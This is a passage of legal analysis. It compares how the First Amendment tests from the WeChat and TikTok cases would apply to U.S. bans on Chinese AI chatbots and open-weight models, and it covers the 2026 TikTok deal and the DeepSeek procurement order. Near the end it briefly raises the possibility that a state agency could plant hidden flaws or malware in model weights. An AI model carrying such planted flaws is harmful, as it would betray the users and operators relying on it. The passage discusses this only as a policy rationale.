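Judge Beeler and the justices both assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, but they required different evidence. Beeler accepted that China posed a general threat but asked for proof that banning WeChat would address it, while the justices accepted an inference from China's laws and past conduct. By their standard, the Commerce Department's memorandum about Tencent's cooperation with Chinese security services might well have been enough to establish the danger. The difference may come partly from who had assessed the threat. Congress passed the 2024 Act by 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, after years of official study, while Commerce had only weeks to draw up the WeChat ban.

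Less restrictive alternatives would also help the WeChat users' case less now. Beeler counted several against the government, but after the TikTok ruling, showing that one of them might have worked is not enough. The users could still cite the justices' observation that the government had not ignored less restrictive approaches "already proven effective," and argue that Commerce did ignore such approaches in WeChat's case. But they would need evidence that those approaches had worked.

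The WeChat users' best remaining argument is that they had no workable substitute for the app. Beeler relied heavily on their evidence of this. The Supreme Court called TikTok a "distinctive" outlet but did not address whether its users had adequate alternatives. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Speech-Platform Cold War*, suggests that the availability of similar platforms outside Chinese control probably influenced the result even though the justices did not mention it. If so, evidence like Elaine Peng's would still distinguish WeChat from TikTok.

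The outcome of a challenge by WeChat users to a new ban would depend on the ban's form. If the president designated WeChat under the 2024 Act, the case would go straight to the D.C. Circuit and the users would probably lose. The government would have a public record, and the users would have to explain why Tencent could not sell. They could raise the unresolved argument about review apps and point out that WeChat had far fewer American users than TikTok. If the government instead repeated the 2020 order, with six weeks' preparation and no sale option, the users would have a good chance of another preliminary injunction in California, where they need only raise serious questions.

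### Criticism and defense of the ruling

Law professor Eric Goldman argued in *Supreme Court Upholds TikTok Ban, and Domestic and Foreign Censors Rejoice* (2025), a post on his blog, that the justices had accepted privacy as a pretext. The data practices they described are normal for social media, he wrote, so legislators could use the same reasoning against almost any platform. They would only have to name a publisher, recite some security findings and leave little time for a challenge. He also mocked the idea of a "conditional ban," because users lose their speech when a platform closes, even if someone else could have prevented the closure. He noted that some TikTok users had already moved to RedNote, an app with more obvious ties to the Chinese government.

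The move to RedNote complicates the data-collection rationale, although the president could designate RedNote too if it met the Act's conditions. In his broader warning, Goldman underrates the limits the justices set. They relied on China's designation as a foreign adversary, Chinese laws on access to data, and the app's 170 million American users, none of which a state legislature could show against a local newspaper it disliked.

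Some privacy advocates welcomed the Court's reasoning. *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* (McBrien, 2025) defended it on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Technology companies had long argued that privacy laws are presumptively unconstitutional because information is speech. The justices instead treated data protection as content-neutral and gave legislatures room to choose their methods. But McBrien thought targeting TikTok alone would do little for privacy, because millions of other apps collect similar data. Someone who accepts that protecting data is a neutral goal could still doubt that it justifies closing a platform, since an ordinary privacy law lets people keep speaking there.

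Two 2026 articles disagree about how unusual the ruling was. One of them, Sharp's *Judicial Underreach*, argues that the justices accepted the government's predictions without asking how likely or imminent the harm was. Sharp also faults them for focusing on data and ignoring wider security concerns, such as foreign control over what Americans see. She wanted strict scrutiny, and she fears that governments will now describe restrictions on speech as rules about infrastructure. But the D.C. Circuit had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the Act, so a stricter test would have helped TikTok only if judges had also demanded better evidence. Considering the wider concerns could even have hurt free speech, because the justices might have accepted the prevention of content manipulation as a justification for the Act.

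Kawaguchi reads the ruling as following earlier cases in which courts deferred to the government, especially Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, which the government had also cited in the WeChat case. The comparison is sound, since the justices quoted Holder on deference. She adds that judges could not examine how an algorithm built in China works, and she expects free-speech protection to weaken as platforms become harder to inspect. This point explains less of the ruling, which rested mainly on concerns about data collection.

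### Delayed enforcement and the 2026 deal

Trump had changed his mind about TikTok before the ruling. In December 2024, as president-elect, he asked the justices to postpone the deadline and called the app a "unique medium for freedom of expression," according to Kawaguchi. TikTok cut off its American users on the evening of January 18 and began restoring service the next day. Apple and Google kept it out of their app stores for 26 days, according to Schutzen's *TikTok on the Clock*, while Oracle and some other providers continued to serve it.

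On January 20, his first day in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the Act for 75 days and to tell providers in writing that they had not violated it. The Congressional Research Service observed that he neither invoked the 90-day extension nor claimed progress toward a sale. He extended the pause several times. In July 2025, after the release of Attorney General Pam Bondi's letters to Apple, Google and other companies, Rozenshtein (2025) accused the Justice Department in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* of claiming that a president may nullify Congress's foreign-affairs powers whenever they are inconvenient. The companies still faced some risk, because the government had told the Supreme Court that it could sue up to five years after a violation.

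In September 2025 Trump approved a plan as a qualified divestiture. The deal closed on January 22, 2026, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each took 15 percent of a new joint venture that runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent threshold at which the Act treats foreign ownership as control.

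ByteDance also still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which is retraining it on American users' data. According to a House Republican Policy Committee memo summarizing Trump's case for the deal, the venture controls the algorithm, the code and content moderation, Oracle stores sensitive data in the United States, and the parties monitor software and data flows. But *TikTok deal is done; Trump wants praise while users fear MAGA tweaks* reports that ByteDance still manages some commercial activities and the connection with TikTok abroad, and that critics doubt the deal ends the "operational relationship."

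Those doubts are reasonable given the Act's wording. A stake below 20 percent helps show that ByteDance no longer controls the app, but the Act separately bans an operational relationship, and Congress specifically mentioned cooperation on the algorithm. Retraining could remove the data problem the justices described without ending that cooperation.

Investors in TikTok's competitors challenged the deal in the D.C. Circuit on March 5, 2026. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), filed later that month, they asked to add a former TikTok employee who alleges that the two companies still work closely together. They say China can still obtain Americans' data and push propaganda through the app. The government said it would ask the court to dismiss the case.

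The administration has since treated the danger as over. In July 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that a 2022 law no longer barred TikTok from federal devices. The Justice Department's lawyers read "owned by ByteDance" in that law to mean a controlling stake. They relied on a letter from the TikTok venture's own general counsel for information about the venture's independence and its work on the algorithm. On August 10, White House budget director Vought (2026) told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that they could use TikTok. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026), saw "very little benefit for very high risk."

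Critics draw opposite conclusions about the original security case. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) argues that it was never serious, because Americans still use the same app and ByteDance still owns part of it. The investors and Schroeder think the danger is real and the government is ignoring it. Trump's conduct alone cannot settle the matter, because he could have been wrong to delay, and his decisions are weak evidence of what Congress believed in 2024.

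The terms of the deal are better evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture largely follows Project Texas, ByteDance's earlier security plan. The government had told the courts that such safeguards were inadequate. It can answer that ByteDance now has only a minority stake and that Americans make up most of the venture's board. But if ByteDance's engineers still supply or maintain important code, the government again depends on the kind of monitoring it had called unworkable. That does not undo the 2025 ruling, in which the justices asked only whether Congress had acted reasonably on the evidence before it, but it gives the next challengers a reason to ask judges to look more closely when the government says that only a ban or sale will work.

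## How the tests apply to Chinese AI chatbots and models

### Where the restrictions stand

No federal rule bars the general public from using a Chinese AI system. The broadest restriction so far applies to the government's own computers. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and to remove any they had. The department didn't make the order public until October 19, Chan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. It does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. Several states had already restricted DeepSeek on their own devices in early 2025.

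U.S. officials discussed wider measures in July 2026, after the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released its Kimi model. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it on their own computers. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered barring American companies from running Chinese models. Officials also considered milder steps, such as regulatory pressure, procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List. That list mainly restricts exports to the companies on it, so it is unclear how far a listing would stop Americans from downloading their models.

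By mid-October the government had neither listed the laboratories nor imposed a general ban, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November Commerce restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers outside China. That rule affects how Chinese companies train their models but does not limit which models Americans may use.

### Bans on government devices

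Governments have the most freedom when they regulate their own equipment. The leading case is Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott, which the Knight Institute brought in July 2023 against Texas's ban on TikTok for state employees. The institute challenged the ban only as it applied to faculty at public universities, some of whom studied or taught about the app. One of them, Jacqueline Vickery, had no computer of her own and used her phone for university email. MediaPost's *Judge Upholds Texas's Partial TikTok Ban* reports that she believed the ban therefore covered her phone.

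Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case on December 11, 2023. He accepted that the ban kept some faculty from using state devices and networks for research and teaching about TikTok. But he treated those devices and networks as a nonpublic forum, meaning government property that has not been opened for public debate. Restrictions there need only be reasonable and neutral between viewpoints, and he found that this one was both, according to Texas Scorecard. Jameel Jaffer, the Knight Institute's director, replied that restricting research on a major platform was not a sensible way to address concerns about data. The institute's page for the case, *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Abbott*, now lists it as concluded and gives the dismissal as the outcome.

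No court has ruled on a similar ban on an AI system, but the DeepSeek order would probably survive under Pitman's reasoning. DHS cited the location of DeepSeek's servers, Chinese authorities' access to company data and possible malware. None of these reasons depends on the opinions in DeepSeek's answers. Federal employees can still use the chatbot at home.

A harder case could come from Virginia, where the governor's *EO 46* bars any person from using DeepSeek's apps over state-run wireless networks. The Texas ban also reached private devices on state networks, which supports Virginia's position. But Pitman's ruling concerned public employees. A student who depends on a public university's network for internet access would lose more than a professor who can switch to a personal laptop.

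### Whether AI output is speech

WeChat and TikTok carried messages and videos that people had made. A chatbot's answers come from a model, so banning a chatbot raises a question that the courts did not face in the WeChat and TikTok cases.

The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech is Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a suit by the mother of a boy who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The chatbot's developer asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage," as WUFT (2025) reported. But she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech."

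Conway's order is weak authority for either side. She faulted the company for not explaining its comparisons between chatbots and other media, such as video games, so a better-argued case could come out differently. FIRE argued in a brief that she had departed from a long tradition of protecting new media. A settlement announced in January 2026 ended the case, according to swspeech.pages.dev, a site on AI and speech law. No appeals court reviewed the order.

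The parties disagreed over whether speech needs a human speaker. The mother relied on an earlier case about Blackie, a talking cat, in which the court doubted that an animal had free-speech rights. The developer called her reliance on that case misplaced, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, raised a similar doubt in Moody v. NetChoice, asking whether a platform's decisions are still expression when an AI system makes them and its programmers cannot explain them.

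*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI output both because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and because AI companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set guardrails. The editorial argument is of little use to DeepSeek itself, because foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But an American company that retrains a Chinese model could make that argument, and users' right to receive information does not depend on the developer's nationality. The questions and instructions users write are also human expression, even though they are addressed to a machine. A court would therefore probably apply some First Amendment review to a general ban, even if it did not accept that a model speaks.

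### A ban on a hosted chatbot

People reach a hosted chatbot through an app or website whose operator receives what they type. The president could ban one most directly by designating the app under the 2024 Act. DeepSeek is based in a foreign adversary country, as the Act requires, but the Act's other conditions describe social media. The company must have more than a million monthly users, and users must be able to see some of what other users produce.

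A chatbot that answers each person privately may fall outside this definition, while one that lets users publish conversations or browse each other's images would fit better. No court has decided this question, and a company could raise it before making any free-speech argument.

Because the Act names ByteDance, those conditions do not apply to its chatbots, such as Doubao and Cici, and on a plain reading the Act already covers them. The Act lifts the ban only for an app that has itself gone through a qualified divestiture, so the TikTok deal would not exempt a chatbot that ByteDance still runs. But the Supreme Court upheld the Act only as applied to TikTok, and ByteDance could argue that the Court's reasoning does not extend to a chatbot with few American users.

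Law professor Josh Blackman argued in January 2025 that the government had a stronger case against DeepSeek than against TikTok. In *If Biden Knocked Tiktok, Can Trump Deep-Six DeepSeek?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that people ask AI apps about everything, including confidential business and legal matters, which creates a risk of blackmail. He also saw less speech at stake because DeepSeek's users do nothing comparable to making TikTok videos. He thought output with little human involvement had a weak claim to First Amendment protection.

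Legal scholar Chinmayi Arun takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure* (2026), she proposes a right to use foreign communication systems as well as to receive foreign ideas, and she extends it to chatbots. She argues that foreign apps reflect the conditions in which engineers built them. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, innovated because they had limited access to advanced chips. A forced sale would remove that influence. Arun also thinks the justices underestimated the burden of the TikTok law because they counted only the app's users. TikTok's videos also circulate on other platforms, and its competitors copy its features. She would let the government regulate specific harms but not close off access.

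Blackman is more convincing about data. The justices had to infer that China might obtain Americans' information through ByteDance, whereas DeepSeek's servers are in China. DHS wrote that creating a DeepSeek account gives the company personal information and may let it track users' devices. But Blackman underrates users' speech interests, because people use chatbots to research and draft what they say. Arun's point about competition applies well to AI, since a cheap foreign model can push American companies to improve. Her argument about association applies less well, because most chatbot conversations involve only one person. No court has adopted the right she proposes, and she expects the Supreme Court to let Congress "and potentially the president" restrict Chinese apps.

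Under the TikTok ruling, a ban on DeepSeek's hosted app would probably survive if the government justified it by data collection alone. Users would have many American chatbots available, unlike the patients in Elaine Peng's WeChat groups. They could often use the same Chinese model through an American company that runs it on US servers. That would help the government show that it was targeting data collection rather than the model's answers. The government would lose this argument if it also banned the downloadable version.

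### A ban on downloading open-weight models

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek became popular in the United States, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a much broader bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, which could include downloaded weights. Congress has not enacted it. The WeChat order and the 2024 Act targeted companies that provide services to an app, but an import ban could make it illegal for a person to download a model. That is closer to punishing someone for receiving foreign material, and it goes further than the mail rule in Lamont, which only required people to request the material.

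The data-collection rationale mostly doesn't apply to models that people run on their own computers. If someone runs DeepSeek's model on a computer in Ohio, their questions stay on that computer. The government would need another reason for a ban, and challengers would first have to show that downloading weights involves speech.

The best precedents for challenging a ban on AI models come from the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a military technology and restricted its export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, supported by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that source code is expression and that the export licensing system was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so it is not binding. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the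 Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it called for intermediate scrutiny because code also performs a function. The Second Circuit also applied intermediate scrutiny in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), upholding an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

Programmers can read source code to learn how a program works, but even specialists cannot read a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, in that way. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) therefore treats weights mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A Lawfare article argues instead that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive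 activity, and that strict scrutiny should apply. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to a Commerce Department agency, also maintains that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

Rozenshtein has the better argument that a model's weights are not themselves speech, but that does not settle whether a ban on Chinese models would be constitutional. People download language models largely to read and write with them, so a law that stops them from doing so affects expression even if the weights are not speech, much as a tax on newsprint affects newspapers. Courts would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny if the government targets the software's functions rather than the content of its output.

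The government could still cite security reasons. DHS warned that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities," which could matter even if the models ran on an American server. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, denied pushing for a ban on Chinese models. But he wrote that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers can't easily add guardrails, monitor their use or withdraw them, according to Reason.

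Hidden flaws are the better reason for treating Chinese models differently, since a Chinese agency could in theory have them planted. The dangers Amodei described apply equally to open models from Google or Meta. The justices allowed Congress to address one part of a problem at a time, so covering only Chinese models would not by itself make a law based on those dangers unconstitutional. But it would make a court more likely to ask whether Chinese origin was the real reason for the law.

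A download ban might also achieve little. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Law-abiding researchers and companies would stop using the banned models, while people with bad intentions could still find copies. The ban would then restrict much speech without improving security, which counts against a law even under intermediate scrutiny. A general ban on downloads is therefore the measure most likely to fail First Amendment review, though no court has considered one.

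### Liability and pressure on American hosts

Many people use open-weight models through an American company that runs them on its own servers. The 2024 Act probably does not cover this arrangement, because it applies to apps that an adversary-controlled company operates, and here the operator is American. A ban on hosting would need a new law or some other legal authority. If the president used the emergency-powers statute, he would have to contend with its exemption for informational materials, which helped defeat the first TikTok ban.

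Officials could instead pressure the hosts informally. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the government dislikes. The case concerned a New York regulator accused of pressuring insurers to cut ties with the gun-rights group. Under that rule, a federal agency could publish evidence that a Chinese model has security flaws and advise companies not to run it, but it could not threaten a cloud company with an investigation because the model repeats Chinese propaganda. If the agency said its threat was based on security, there would be a dispute about its motive, as in the Backpage case.

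Liability rules are easier to defend if they cover every model. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) favors mandatory safety testing for all models over a ban on Chinese ones, and Amodei has also called for testing before release. Such a rule would not single out any country or viewpoint, but requiring official approval before publishing weights could itself be a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system because the status of weights is uncertain. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film-censorship case, the Supreme Court required licensing officials to act quickly and to bear the burden of defending a refusal in court. A licensing law for AI models could include the same safeguards.

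### Restricting a model for its pro-Beijing answers

Blackman's second reason for acting against DeepSeek was that its answers favor the Chinese government. He quoted a New York Times report that they largely reflect the Chinese Communist Party's worldview. Using this reason to justify a ban would weaken the U.S. government's case in court, because the ban would then be content-based and would also favor one side of a political debate, which courts almost never allow. A law-blog post republished as Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical Florida ban on ChatGPT criticizing the state's governor. Florida could impose that ban if AI output had no protection at all.

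The government would answer, as it did in TikTok's case, that it objects to covert foreign control regardless of the message. The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument, but the Supreme Court did not endorse it.

The argument about covert content manipulation is less persuasive for AI models than for TikTok. TikTok's users cannot see why a video reached them, but anyone can put the same political question to a Chinese model and an American one and compare the answers. Subtler bias would be harder to catch. But if a model's weights are open, researchers can test it at length and companies can change it. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. A court applying strict scrutiny would have to ask why testing, labels and retraining were not enough.

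### Evidence, and deference to a president

The four products differ most in the facts that mattered to the courts in the WeChat and TikTok cases. No court has ruled on banning either kind of AI product, so the entries for AI are inferences from those cases.

| | Data reaching China | Substitutes | Evidence for a ban | Option of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat | Tencent could obtain messages and other user data | Few for Chinese speakers with contacts in China | "Modest" at first, fuller by October 2020 | None in the 2020 order |
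| TikTok | ByteDance could obtain extensive user data | Other video apps, though the justices did not weigh them | Years of study by Congress and the executive branch | Yes, and a deal closed in 2026 |
| Hosted chatbot | Questions and account details go to the operator, in DeepSeek's case on servers in China | Many American chatbots, and often the same model on US servers | DHS findings about government use | Yes, if the 2024 Act applies, but China might object |
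| Open-weight model | None in normal use on US computers | American open-weight models | Possible hidden flaws and misuse | No practical equivalent, because copies are already public |

The justices called the TikTok law a "conditional ban," but the condition, a sale, might be harder to meet for DeepSeek's app. In October 2026 Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, as Chan reported, and it could use such rules to block a transfer. The D.C. Circuit refused to count China's objections against Congress, so a blocked transfer alone would probably not prevent a ban on the app. Selling model weights that anyone can copy would accomplish nothing, and a ban on them would have no condition that the developer could meet.

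An executive order would probably receive less deference than the 2024 Act did. The TikTok rulings relied on years of work by both Congress and the executive branch, while a president acting alone would have only the executive's own record, which Judge Beeler found insufficient in 2020. Still, judges generally accept a president's judgment about foreign threats, and in Holder, which the justices quoted on deference, the Court upheld a law partly based on the executive branch's assessment.

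The government already has better evidence about DeepSeek than it first gave Beeler about WeChat. DHS issued its order on the recommendation of a federal council that reviews supply-chain risks, and it cited DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a House committee report and a security company's analysis of the iPhone app. Those sources support a claim that the hosted app endangers users' data, but they are much weaker support for banning the weights. The order also concerns what government employees and vendors might reveal, not the general public.

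A president who designated a chatbot under the 2024 Act would be in a stronger position than one who relied on emergency powers, because Congress wrote the Act's designation procedure and would receive a report on the specific threat before the ban began. But the president, not Congress, would make the finding about the app. Challengers could cite the same administration's decision to let TikTok back onto federal devices and question whether Chinese apps were as dangerous as the government said.
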